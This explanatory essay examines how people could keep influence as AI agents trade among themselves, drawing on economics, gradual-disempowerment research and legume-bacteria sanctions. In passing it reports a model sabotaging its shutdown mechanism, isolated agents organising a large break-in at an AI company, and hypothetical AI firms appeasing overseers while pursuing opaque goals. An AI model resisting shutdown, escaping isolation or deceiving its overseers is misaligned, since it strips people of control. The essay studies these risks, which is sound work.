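# How people could keep meaningful influence when AI systems deal mainly with one another

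## What human influence means when AI agents mostly deal with each other

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts in the world, for example by paying, ordering or signing. A system that compares flights, books one, pays for it and later claims the refund is an agent in this sense, but a chatbot that only recommends a flight is not. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes systems that take a general instruction, such as turning $100,000 into a million dollars on a retail platform, and form and carry out a plan that involves trading with others.

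An agent-to-agent dealing is a transaction, negotiation or decision in which every immediate party is an AI agent. People are still involved as owners, customers or officials, but they do not take part in the exchange. If most of the economy and most administration came to run this way, people would need ways to shape the results without taking part. People discussing this problem use "influence" and "control" to mean several different things, and a solution for one often does not work for another.

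### An invented example

A fictional food wholesaler buys vegetables, dairy and grain from farms and sells them to shops, hospitals and school kitchens. Four AI agents, each with a different owner, do its office work. The wholesaler rents the buying agent from a procurement company and the pricing agent from a software firm. The insurance agent belongs to the insurer that covers the stock, and the auditing agent belongs to an accountancy firm. Together the agents make a million dealings a day, or nearly twelve a second, with five people nominally in charge.

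Suppose frost ruins the lettuce in one region. The buying agent requests offers from the agents of forty farms elsewhere and negotiates with six of them. The insurance agent raises the premium on lettuce that has to travel further, and the pricing agent passes the cost on to the school kitchens. The kitchens' own agents switch half the order to cabbage, and the auditing agent files a record. All of this takes four seconds, and the children eat cabbage on Thursday without any person having decided that they should.

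### How much agent-to-agent dealing exists today

Trade today is still far from the wholesaler example, although some figures make it look closer. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that non-human traffic passed half of all internet traffic in 2026. They write for Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of more than a fifth of the web, so they have a wide view. But their count includes bots of every kind, and these bots mostly read. By June 2026, 52 percent of crawler requests were collecting material to train AI models. Agents that carry out tasks in a browser made up only about 1.7 percent of AI-driven traffic in 2025, according to data from the security company Human Security, summarised in *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*.

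Purchases are a more relevant measure. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) found that agents placed 197 times as many orders with the online merchants in Forter's network between 26 and 30 November 2026 as in the 2025 peak season. This doesn't show what share of orders came from agents, since the 2025 base may have been small, but data from payment companies gives a better idea. Lichtenberg reports in *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (2026) that agents made less than 0.5 percent of the transactions that the payment company Adyen processed from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026) cites a New York Times figure of $20 million for agents' orders through Adyen's competitor Stripe over the same days. That equals 0.05 percent of the $40 billion in total payments that Stripe handled over those days a year earlier.

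Most of these purchases were not agent-to-agent either. In the week of 23 November, 80 percent of agents' orders on Forter's network went through shops' ordinary web pages, where agents fill in the same forms people do. The other 20 percent used a commerce protocol, a standard by which the shop hands its checkout to the agent, and even there the shop's side may be plain software with no AI. In early September, protocols carried 85 percent of agents' orders. Their share shrank as Muse, a Meta agent that shops through ordinary pages, arrived and took about half of all agents' orders. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that "AI traffic" to American shops rose 91 percent in a year, but this measure counts people who click on a link and then shop for themselves.

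Payments from one program to another come closest to the definition. x402 is an open protocol that lets software pay other software, often for a piece of data or a slice of computing time. Visa's *agentic payments from the ground up*, which draws on data from the analytics firm Artemis, counts 109.6 million x402 payments from the protocol's launch in May 2025 to 21 April 2026, excluding identified tests and sham trades. They were worth $15.0 million in total, or about 14 cents each. American shoppers spent more than $15.0 million in a single minute at the peak of Cyber Monday, according to Adobe. The x402 total does not show how many of the payers were AI agents and how many were simple scripts. Monthly volume fell by about 77 percent between November 2025 and May 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*.

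None of this is much evidence about ordering, insuring and auditing between businesses, which is where the wholesaler's case would fall. The consumer figures could also change quickly. Ndidi Oteh, who runs the marketing group Accenture Song, expects agents to make about 10 percent of purchases around the next Cyber Monday, Lichtenberg reports. Accenture sells advice on preparing for agent shopping, and in its own January 2026 survey only 9 percent of consumers were open to fully autonomous shopping.

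### Being well off, being in charge and having influence

People can be well off without having influence. Suppose the wholesaler's agents do so well that food gets cheaper, profits rise and the five people in charge grow rich. It would still be unclear whether those five, the farmers or the schools could have chosen a different outcome. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term relative disempowerment for the large-scale version, in which people keep considerable wealth in absolute terms while their part in economic decisions shrinks. Under what it calls absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs although the economy is rich by standard measures. National output could rise in both cases, so growth statistics would not reliably warn of either.

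The same paper uses "alignment" for the degree to which a system satisfies what people want, and applies the word to markets and states as well as to AI systems. A system can be aligned with people who have no influence over it. A pricing agent that happens to treat the school kitchens well is aligned with them even if they have no means of changing it, but they then can't ensure that the good treatment continues. Alignment also depends on whose wants are counted, since a pricing agent could suit the wholesaler's owners perfectly and overcharge every school in the county.

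Formal authority is the legal or nominal right to decide, whether or not using it changes anything. The five people at the wholesaler have plenty of it, since they may cancel any order and end any contract. But if each of them judged one dealing a minute for eight hours, together they would get through 2,400 of the million dealings. They would do better to change the agents' general instructions, but the outcome would then depend on how the agents interpret them and how everyone else's agents respond.

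A person has effective influence over an outcome if the outcome would be different had they wanted something different and everything else stayed the same. Suppose a wholesaler's managing director wants to keep buying from a small local dairy that charges slightly more, and tells the buying agent to do so. The insurance agent raises the premium because relying on one small supplier is a risk. The pricing agent adds the increase to the price of milk, and the schools' agents buy their milk elsewhere. Within a month the wholesaler has no use for the dairy's milk. Every agent did its job and nobody disobeyed the director, but the dairy lost the contract just as it would have without the instruction. Influence also comes in degrees. For example, the director might still have been able to save the contract at twice the cost, or after a year of talks with the insurer.

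Much simpler systems already produce results that no principal ordered. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which separate pricing algorithms, playing against one another repeatedly, arrived at prices above the competitive level. They also cite evidence from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing was introduced there in 2017.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) call disempowerment permanent only if humanity has lost both its meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way of restoring it. They allow that people might stay alive and prosperous throughout. On their account, delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, because people who hand over decisions may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

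The wholesaler could dismiss its agents tomorrow if it still had staff who knew the farmers, records that a person could follow and another supplier of agents. After ten years it may have none of these, though its legal position is unchanged. Skills may disappear before the jobs do. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms and individuals have less reason to invest in human abilities once they expect machines to take over the task. A firm that lets its agents decide nearly everything but keeps a trained buying team in reserve may therefore be safer than one that still makes its own decisions while its last experienced buyers retire.

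### Influence of humanity, influence of particular people

Humanity as a whole can hold a great deal of influence while most people hold almost none. If one investor bought the wholesaler and its four agents, and got the agents to obey exactly, human control over that part of the food trade would increase, but the farmers, the schools and the staff would probably have less say than before. In the opposite case, a thousand small shareholders have equal votes but no influence, because the resolutions they pass don't affect what the agents do.

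Debate about AI and power has often focused on the risk of power concentrating in a small group of people. Kulveit and colleagues ask for equal attention to the possibility that power passes to AI systems at the expense of people generally. Remedies for one risk can worsen the other. Giving owners more control over their agents guards against losing power to AI systems, but it may also speed up the concentration of power among owners. A proposal to preserve "human influence" therefore needs to specify which people's influence it would preserve.

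### The explicit and the implicit channel

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep large systems, such as economies and states, roughly in line with what people want. The explicit channel consists of deliberate acts such as votes, purchases, strikes, boycotts and orders to subordinates. The implicit channel works without anyone trying to steer the system. A system that runs on human work has to keep its workers alive and both able and willing to work, and much of what it does to achieve this is good for them.

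Before AI agents, a wholesaler might have employed two hundred buyers and clerks. It had to pay them enough to live within reach of the office, could not work them twenty hours a day, and had to allow for a clerk refusing to send spoiled milk to a hospital. Nobody voted for or ordered these limits. When agents take over the clerks' work, the limits lapse for that work without any change in the rules, although the firm may still need drivers and warehouse hands.

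The American economy still depends heavily on people. According to the same paper, consumer spending is about 70 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. The two figures are related, since most people can spend because they earn.

The channels overlap in practice. A strike is an explicit act, but it works only because the employer needs the strikers, so it also relies on the implicit channel. Leverage is influence that comes from being able to give or withhold something the other side needs. How much leverage a party has depends on outside options, meaning what each side gets if it stops dealing with its present partner. The clerks have leverage if the wholesaler would have nobody to do the work without them, but very little if it could rent another agent instead.

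People can use orders and laws to influence dealings between AI agents. Many transactions have to pass through a control point, such as a payment system, a registry or a data centre, and whoever governs it can set a condition for every transaction without reading any of them. Votes also have legal force whether or not anyone needs the voters' labour, though it is much less certain that they would keep that force for long if nobody needed that labour. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover.

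### What ecology and international relations can offer

Ecology and international relations have long studied parties with unequal power and different aims who live side by side. Ecologists study mutualism, a relation that benefits both of two species, and ask what stops one partner from benefiting without giving anything back. One possible answer is sanctions, in which a partner penalizes the other, or withholds a benefit, for contributing too little. Scholars of international relations study how weak states get by among strong ones. They also study the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides would prefer fails because one of them will later be able and tempted to break it. Researchers in neither field can assume goodwill or a common ruler, so both fields are worth consulting about agents whose goals nobody can be sure of. The main difference is that people build, train and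 can copy AI systems, which no species or state can do to its rivals.

Domestication is perhaps the closest natural parallel to shaping AI agents, but breeders need generations, and they cannot copy a grown sheepdog with all it has learned. Kulveit and colleagues note that developers can duplicate an AI system for the cost of the computing power and quickly retrain it for new tasks. Hadfield and Koh add that a principal could in principle choose the preferences of the agent that bargains for it, far more freely than when hiring a human negotiator. If that held fully, people would have a source of influence over AI agents that a weak state lacks over a strong one.

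It does not hold fully. Hadfield and Koh write that, with today's training methods, developers cannot be certain what an agent is optimising for. They also cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down. Copying agents also has a drawback for people, because it lets a firm replace two hundred clerks as easily as one. Rather few people have the power to build and train agents. The five people at the wholesaler trained none of the four agents they depend on, and two of those agents work for somebody else.

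## Influence from being needed, and how competition wears it away

The wholesaler's two hundred clerks had influence because the firm could not trade without them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states depend on people in the same way, and may serve people less well if AI takes over their work. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

### From lost work to lost influence

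If AI takes over the work, labour's 60 percent share of American GDP will shrink, and consumer spending's 70 percent share will probably shrink too unless people get money some other way. People will also be less able to apply pressure deliberately. A boycott hurts less when the boycotters have less to spend, and an industry that most people would be ashamed to work in can use AI instead.

This can happen without anyone intending it. A firm that has a person approve every investment and every choice of supplier will be slower than its rivals, and may eventually be unable to compete. Regulation adds to the pressure, because employing a person brings minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, while AI labour had few comparable costs when Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025. They also expect AI to be more effective than people at following the bad incentives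 that already exist in markets and states. People sometimes resist such incentives, like the clerk who refused to send spoiled milk to a hospital.

Culture depends on people to carry it. An ideology that ruins its believers tends to disappear, because their communities lose out to others. If AI systems can write, spread and preserve ideas, an idea can survive however much it harms people. A mild early case is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Conversations with it became news stories, the stories became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later make other companies' models imitate it. States also depend on people, for taxes, soldiers and officials.

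The economy, culture and the state can correct one another, as when voters regulate companies, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful influence passes between them just as readily. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both policy and attitudes to smoking. Fixing the problem in one area can also move it to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy food again, but they now depend on the government more than it depends on them.

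Under relative disempowerment, people might live well on dividends or a basic income while nearly all new activity went into computing infrastructure and calculations that no person could follow. Absolute disempowerment could then follow if AI-run firms that get more out of an acre or a kilowatt-hour outbid people for it, making necessities more expensive while entertainment cost almost nothing. Wages would be a poor warning sign, because in a simplified trajectory that Kulveit and colleagues plot, they rise as automation spreads and then collapse before it is complete.

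### The production web

Andrew Critch told an earlier version of this story in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Competing software companies sell a management assistant that analyses a firm's cash flow and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also run their staff directly, and firms that hold back from using it this way fall behind. Before long, mostly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Critch calls this network the production web, and it can run with no input from companies outside it.

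People do well at first. The web sells them goods at very low prices, and the workers it replaces receive generous payments. But its companies settle their accounts in digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves auditors with little to examine. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Competition law depends on showing harm to consumers, which is hard when goods are so cheap. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are working towards something other than serving people, people depend on them too heavily to shut them down. The web gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and other things that people need and machines do not.

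In one of Critch's retellings of the story, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves and regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the web's firms. Those countries' economies boom, and stricter countries follow or become insignificant. Every version ends the same way because competitive pressure to produce drives events, whoever carries out each step. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Fixing one company's AI may therefore change little, so Critch recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well.

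The story is an illustration, without evidence that its steps are likely. Its weakest point is ownership. A firm whose AI did what the shareholders wanted could be just as automated, trade with the same firms, produce as efficiently and then pay out the profits. Critch's firms stop serving people's interests because their real objectives come from training and are opaque. If AI systems did what their owners wanted, the story would need another reason for the owners to lose out.

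### Two teams in competition

A simple model from the debate about gradual disempowerment shows how competition could wear away people's influence. Teams A and B each consist of people and AI systems, and the people start out in charge. Every week, each team decides whether its people stay in charge for another week. The people in A tell their AI to make A as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The people in B ask for the same, on condition that they remain in charge. The more powerful team at the end of the week survives. Without that condition, A can do everything B can and more, so A should win, and its people end up no longer in charge.

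How far B falls behind A depends largely on whether B's condition weakens it once or repeatedly. Suppose the condition reduces B's power relative to A by one percent each week. After a year B has about 59 percent of A's power, and after ten years about half a percent. If B instead loses 20 percent once, perhaps through the work of making its AI trustworthy, it stays at 80 percent of A's power permanently.

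The rule that only the stronger team survives makes the ending abrupt, but a recurring setback would make B insignificant even if both teams survived. The rule matters far more when the setback happens only once. One critic of the model assumes B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead. Without a delay, B wins half the time. If B spends a month making its AI safe, it wins only when it started more than a month ahead, which happens one time in three. If the safety work succeeds half the time, B's people win and keep control in one case out of six. That is a heavy loss, but the critic attributes it to misaligned AI and a reckless rival, not to a gradual process.

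Whether the disadvantage recurs depends on what "in charge" means. If people approve decisions, they cause a delay every time, because AI systems may finish in seconds a discussion that would take people hours or weeks. If people only keep the proceeds and the final say over their use, B's AI can compete as hard as A's and hand over the results. Defenders of the model reply that this arrangement also needs repeated and expensive checks. An obedient AI might truthfully offer to build a successor that would win the competition but had only a 90 percent chance of being loyal. Some teams would accept. After ten such successors, if nobody corrected a failure, the chance that the latest one was still loyal would be about 35 percent.

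The model also does not include anyone who could stop the contest. A law that held both teams to B's condition would remove A's advantage, provided it applied to every serious competitor.

### What a bottleneck is worth

People could keep influence in such a contest if the winning teams still needed them. Two inputs are complements when more of one makes the other more valuable, as when extra lorries make drivers more valuable. AI could raise the value of human work in the same way, but this becomes less likely once AI can do that work too.

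In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what happens to the economy in the long run if AI can do every job. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that computers can do any valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless the amount of that work, or its value, also grows without limit. Food and energy production are likely examples. He calls other work, such as crafts or hospitality, supplementary because the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays the same.

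Restrepo proves that the economy eventually automates every bottleneck, since growth would stall on any that it left to people alone. People may still do some of this work alongside machines. In the simplest case, with one kind of worker and only bottleneck work, output becomes

Y = k(Q + αH)

where Q is total computing power, H is the number of workers, α is the computing power it takes to replace one worker, and k is the output from one unit of computing power. The wage is kα, the value of the computing power that a worker saves, and it stays there however large Q gets. Labour's share of income is αH/(Q + αH), which falls towards zero.

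The plus sign in this formula matters more for people's influence than the wage does. In an economy with output Q^0.4 × H^0.6, a common textbook form that gives labour 60 percent of income, output falls by 34 percent if half the workers stay at home and to zero if they all do. In Restrepo's economy, a complete walkout reduces output by exactly the wage bill. Once labour's share of income is one percent, a general strike reduces output by only one percent, so people could earn good wages and still have almost no leverage as workers.

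That point may be some way off. Restrepo roughly estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second, so eight billion people perform at least 8 × 10^24. Citing a 2023 estimate, he puts the peak capacity of all computers at about 10^21, which would have to grow 8,000-fold to match the lowest figure for humanity. Efficient software could bring the point much closer, because a job may need far less computing power than a brain uses.

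Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so an efficient economy must pay them at least as much. The proof assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs. If workers needed farmland for their zone, they would have to bid for it against AI firms, which is the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe. Restrepo expects this effect to be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

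In *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) argue that the gain for workers is much less certain. The proof compares full automation with none, but today's workers start from a partly automated economy. Wages have tended to fall when automation took over the most expert part of a job. In a simple model in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), machines substitute perfectly for workers, and wages fall as machines accumulate.

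A single essential task that only people could do would change the outcome. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that AI takes over all mental work but can never do some essential physical task. If output has the multiplicative form and physical work has an exponent of 0.3, labour permanently keeps 30 percent of income, and a walkout would still stop production. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats human checking of AI agents' work as the bottleneck.

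Thompson and colleagues suggest that computers can't replace sport, because its value depends on human struggle and achievement. But they add that an economy can grow indefinitely if AI can do enough of the other tasks. Athletes could therefore be irreplaceable to their fans and still have little leverage over anything else.

Workers' leverage may also peak just before it disappears. Restrepo finds that wages for each skill change smoothly if a shortage of computing power holds automation back. If automation is held back by AI's limited abilities instead, the last people able to do an essential task can earn a large premium until AI learns it. Their pay then drops at once to the cost of the computing power that could replace them. While they earn that premium, workers would do well to bargain for something that lasts longer, such as shares or legal rights.

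### Firms without people

Restrepo's model does not cover how firms are organised, but it matters to workers whether AI replaces them inside a firm or replaces the whole firm. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) imagine an economy of six coders, six writers and two coordinators, then add AI workers that any firm can copy at a fixed cost. A firm is held back by its weaker skill, so a coder alone has a competence of 1.8, while coders and writers in equal numbers reach 5. A well-mixed human team can therefore outperform AI that is better than the average person. When AI of average human ability arrives, all fourteen people keep their jobs, but the pay of coders and writers falls from 4.15 to 2.90 times the cost of running one AI copy.

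Imas and colleagues then show two ways in which coders and writers could lose their jobs. In the gradual case, AI is slightly worse at coordinating than the human coordinators, and its skill at coding and writing improves from 3 to 3.4. The number of these specialists in a mixed firm falls steadily from 4.58 (the model allows fractions) to zero at a skill of about 3.3. In the sudden case, AI's skill at coding and writing stays at 4 while its coordination improves. All twelve specialists keep working until AI coordination reaches about 0.85, on a scale where specialists have 0.75 and human coordinators 0.97. At that point, firms made up only of AI undercut the all-human firms, and all the specialists lose their jobs.

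In both cases people refuse to work for less than it costs to run an AI copy. When Imas and colleagues lower this minimum to a quarter of that cost, the specialists keep jobs even when AI surpasses every person at every skill. They work in a small market, where a giant AI firm can't gain much from its size. Imas and colleagues limit this result to AI that has only just passed that threshold.

Sudden displacement leaves workers little to bargain with. Staff in a firm that uses both people and AI can see their numbers falling and negotiate while the firm still needs some of them. Staff in an all-human firm have full leverage over their employer, but the employer may be about to go out of business, and a strike would make that happen sooner.

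How close this is depends on how well AI agents work together, and so far they work together rather badly. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which teams of agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, and a September 2026 interview in which the researcher Noam Brown attributed less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents. But in security tests in July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents set up a message board, exchanged 70,000 messages and organised a 700-agent break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues count this as a breakdown because the agents were not doing their assigned tasks, but the incident also suggests that agents can organise themselves on a large scale without being asked.

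Firms without people might also stop buying from people. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models traders who divide their money in fixed proportions between their own products and those of others. Money that a trader spends on someone who buys nothing back never returns. With two traders, buying the other's product pays in the long run only if it gives at least 1 + 1/q times as much value per dollar as the buyer's own, where q is the share of the seller's money spent on the buyer's products. The seller's product must therefore be at least twice as good if the seller spends everything on the buyer's products, and at least three times as good if the seller spends half.

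In the next example, there are two people and two AI systems, and both AI systems offer every buyer better value than either person does. The AI systems never buy from the people, so the people would run out of money if they bought from the AI systems. In every equilibrium, the people and the AI systems don't trade with each other, and the people get no benefit from AI.

This result depends on the strong assumption that the value of a dollar's worth of each product never changes. People therefore can't win customers by charging less, as they do to stay in work in the models of Restrepo and of Imas and colleagues. In Cai and colleagues' model, people also keep an economy of their own, much like Restrepo's zone without AI. In practice, they would have to keep the land and energy it needs.

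### Growth without human customers

Automated firms could keep growing even if few people could afford their products. GDP also includes investment and government purchases, so consumer spending can shrink as a share while the total grows. Suppose American consumer spending grew by 2 percent a year from its present 70 percent of GDP, and the rest of GDP grew by 10 percent a year. After twenty years, consumers would be spending almost 50 percent more than they do today, but their share would have fallen to about 34 percent.

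The economy could therefore grow, as national accounts measure it, with little human demand, provided somebody keeps choosing to build the next data centre instead of consuming. That could be a few very rich owners, states in an arms race, or AI systems that control money themselves. The economic models do not show how likely this is. Thompson and colleagues point out that Restrepo's measure of output combines what the economy produces with how much consumers value it, so production that nobody valued would not count as growth. They also note that people's wants change as they get richer, and that people can have enough of some things. Whether people would still matter as customers thus depends largely on who controls the profits.

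### Whether aligned AI removes the problem

Tom Davidson, who studies risks from advanced AI, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people would control AI systems. Human wages may disappear, but if AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people and can have AI invest on their behalf. If AI systems did earn wages, companies could make more copies of them until those wages barely covered the cost of running them.

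Davidson accepts that most people own little capital and would lose economic power. But he thinks this would concentrate power among a few people, and he sees no convincing way for them to lose it too unless AI is misaligned. The few dozen people who lead the most powerful states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading and agree on limits. Davidson guesses that total disempowerment despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

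The reply from the paper's side is that AI will mostly be aligned to institutions, not to individual people. A tax office's AI will serve the tax office, and a company's AI will serve the company. The people who run an institution serve it too, and often have little freedom to change its course. If a government's AI obeyed the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, and both officials and citizens would resist. If it obeyed the state, the president might end up signing whatever the AI prepared, much as a constitutional monarch does. The wholesaler's director who could not save the dairy's contract was in a similar position, although no AI had disobeyed.

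This reply is incomplete because it doesn't explain why two possible safeguards would not be enough. Leaders who noticed their power slipping could try to change the AI's goals, and an AI faithful to a state's declared purposes would presumably protect its citizens. Part of the dispute is also about what "alignment" means. Both sides could probably agree that AI that did what humanity would want on reflection would remove the problem. They disagree about whether AI that does what its developer wants and handles conflicting wishes tolerably well would remove most of the danger. Davidson thinks it would, and the paper's side does not.

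Davidson also doubts that moderately misaligned AI would stay that way for long, because companies would put millions of AI systems to work on alignment. If those systems were loyal enough, each generation would help improve the next. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would be the familiar one of AI seeking power. But when he tried to make the best case for gradual disempowerment, he found it more convincing than he had expected. In that scenario, about twenty leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs, and products that flatter their users and play down distant risks outsell truthful ones. People who profit from slightly disloyal AI adopt beliefs that justify it, while more careful people use less AI and lose ground. This is close to the two-team model, with the disadvantage recurring because customers keep choosing the less loyal product.

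Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose their work or autonomy organise, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and screenwriters did when they contested the use of AI in 2023. Jedlička thinks today's skilled professionals may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to take different paths, which makes a uniform worldwide decline unlikely.

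This makes a smooth decline less plausible, but people could still lose the conflict. Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and the screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed people to write. Differences between countries help only if the cautious ones can stay cautious under competition, and in Critch's scenario with the automated banks they can't. Resistance is therefore more likely to work while employers and governments still depend on the people resisting.

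### What each side would have to show

The case that most people would lose their leverage as workers is much stronger than the case that everybody would lose power, and Davidson largely accepts the first claim. Supporters of the second would have to show that keeping people in charge is a continuing burden even when AI follows instructions well, and that laws can't impose that burden on all competitors. They would also have to explain how owners and heads of government lose control, because otherwise a few people would still rule.

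Sceptics would have to show that a shareholder or a minister could still change what a highly automated institution does, without unacceptable losses, after everyone who understood its work had left. If they expect power to concentrate, they also need to explain what influence people who own little would keep.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring some of this by tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much these systems spend without supervision. Researchers could also compare firms that keep human approval with similar firms that drop it. If the first group fell behind once and then kept pace, that would support the sceptics, whereas falling further behind every year would support the two-team model.

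## How unequal species sustain cooperation, and a model that applies this to AI

Both species gain from a mutualism, but an individual often gains most by taking the benefit and giving little back. If individuals that give less leave more offspring, they become more common, and the mutualism can turn into exploitation or end. Biologists understand in some detail how certain species prevent this, even when their partners evolve much faster.

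### Peas and their bacteria

Peas, beans and other legumes need nitrogen but can't use the nitrogen in the air. Soil bacteria called rhizobia can convert, or "fix", it into a form that plants can use. The bacteria enter the roots, where the plant forms small swellings called nodules around them and feeds them carbon in return for nitrogen. The bacteria reproduce much faster than the plant. Plants usually have one generation a year, while bacteria can divide every few hours, according to *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* (Chen, Raisin and colleagues, 2025). One bacterium can have millions of descendants in a nodule within weeks.

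Fixing nitrogen takes bacteria a lot of energy. A mutant that stopped doing it could use that energy to reproduce, and the plant would survive because other strains in its roots kept fixing nitrogen. *An evolutionary perspective on increasing net benefits to crops from symbiotic microbes* (Denison and Muller, 2022) describes a model of this by West and colleagues. In the model, if each plant hosts a single strain, helpful strains do well because their plants grow more. With a realistic number of strains per plant, a strain that contributes nothing does better than any strain that contributes something. Biologists call such a strain a cheater, though the term doesn't imply intent.

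Plants could respond with partner choice, keeping poor partners out from the start, or with sanctions after letting them in. In *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis*, Westhoek, Field and colleagues (2017) tested pea plants to see which they use. Earlier experiments had compared natural strains that differed in many ways, so one strain might have won more nodules just because it swam better. Westhoek and colleagues disabled a single gene that the bacteria need for fixing nitrogen and left the strain otherwise unchanged. They also added marker genes so that staining would turn one strain's nodules magenta and the other's blue.

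The experiment used 49 pea plants, grown for three weeks. Seven received only water, and the other 42 received nitrogen-fixing and non-fixing bacteria in ratios of 1:10, 1:1 or 10:1. The fixing strain formed nodules almost exactly in proportion to its share of the mixture. It would have formed more than that if the peas had kept the non-fixing strain out. For every extra percentage point of fixing bacteria in the mixture, their share of nodules rose by 0.99 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.95 to 1.02). The nodules then grew to different sizes. Those with fixing bacteria covered 1.20 square millimetres on average and those with non-fixing bacteria only about 0.52, which suggests that the plants had cut supplies to the non-fixing bacteria.

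The bacteria fix nitrogen only once they are inside a nodule, so the plant cannot assess their performance beforehand. Plants might evolve to recognise one type of cheater, but Westhoek and colleagues argue that they would lose the resulting arms race because new types of bacteria appear so quickly. Sanctions depend on how much nitrogen the plant receives, so they also work against new types of cheater. Partner choice can work where past behaviour is known. For example, some reef fish avoid cleaner fish that have bitten their healthy tissue instead of eating parasites.

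Sanctions are imperfect, too. Cheaters in smaller nodules don't necessarily leave fewer descendants, and in one soybean experiment non-fixing bacteria were no worse off after five weeks. Denison and Muller report that a soybean variety penalised nodules that fixed nitrogen at up to a third of the normal rate but mostly spared those that fixed it at half the normal rate. Pea plants penalised a strain that fixed nitrogen at a quarter of the normal rate if a better strain was present, but spared it if the only other strain fixed none. Some rhizobia also make a substance that interferes with the plant's hormones, and they store more carbon while the plant grows less.

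The partnership has nevertheless lasted for millions of years, partly because a plant that imposes a sanction can use the carbon it saves. It doesn't have to sacrifice anything for other plants. People who try to sanction AI systems often lack this advantage.

### When the plant can get nitrogen elsewhere

Fertiliser lets a plant get nitrogen for less carbon, which could make it less selective about its bacterial partners. Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?*, tested this on bean plants whose roots they split between two halves of a pouch. They gave one half an ordinary strain that keeps some of the plant's carbon for itself, and the other half a mutant that can't do this and delivers more nitrogen for the carbon it uses.

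Without fertiliser, the efficient strain's nodules weighed 4.3 milligrams on average and the ordinary strain's 3.1, a statistically weak difference (p = 0.08). With the highest dose of nitrate, the weights fell to 1.9 and 1.6 milligrams, and the difference could easily have been chance. Fertiliser therefore seemed to remove the reward for efficiency. But it also halved the ordinary strain's carbon store, from 0.17 to 0.08 picograms per cell, so hoarding brought less benefit. Oono and colleagues could not tell which strain would do better overall.

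Field evidence is also mixed. Oono and colleagues cite work by Weese and colleagues suggesting that years of added nitrogen made beneficial rhizobia relatively less common. Schmidt, Weese and Lau found that different ways of managing crops had little effect on the partnership, but the farming systems they compared also differed in soil structure and organic content, which could have hidden an effect of fertiliser.

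The clearest result is that both strains did worse when the plant needed them less. Chen and colleagues saw something similar in barrel medic, a small relative of alfalfa. Heavily fertilised plants had pale nodules like those that house cheaters, even though their bacteria could fix nitrogen. These bacteria were much like the wholesaler's clerks once the firm could rent an agent. Sanctions are useful to people only while they are in the plant's position, able to withhold something AI systems need.

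### Evolving slowly and living apart

When two species cooperate, the one that evolves more slowly can get the larger share of the benefit. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) models two species, one of which evolves eight times faster than the other. Both benefit from joint effort, but each does best if the other makes the effort. Without extra rewards for cooperating, the faster species gets the larger share, but the slower one does if the rewards are large enough. A slow host with many fast partners also tends to do well, but the faster species has the advantage if individuals of both species have many partners.

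People and AI systems would probably each have many partners, which is the less favourable case for people. But in this model everyone in a group is rewarded, including those that contribute nothing, so it doesn't cover cases where the slow side can penalise individual cheaters, as a pea plant does.

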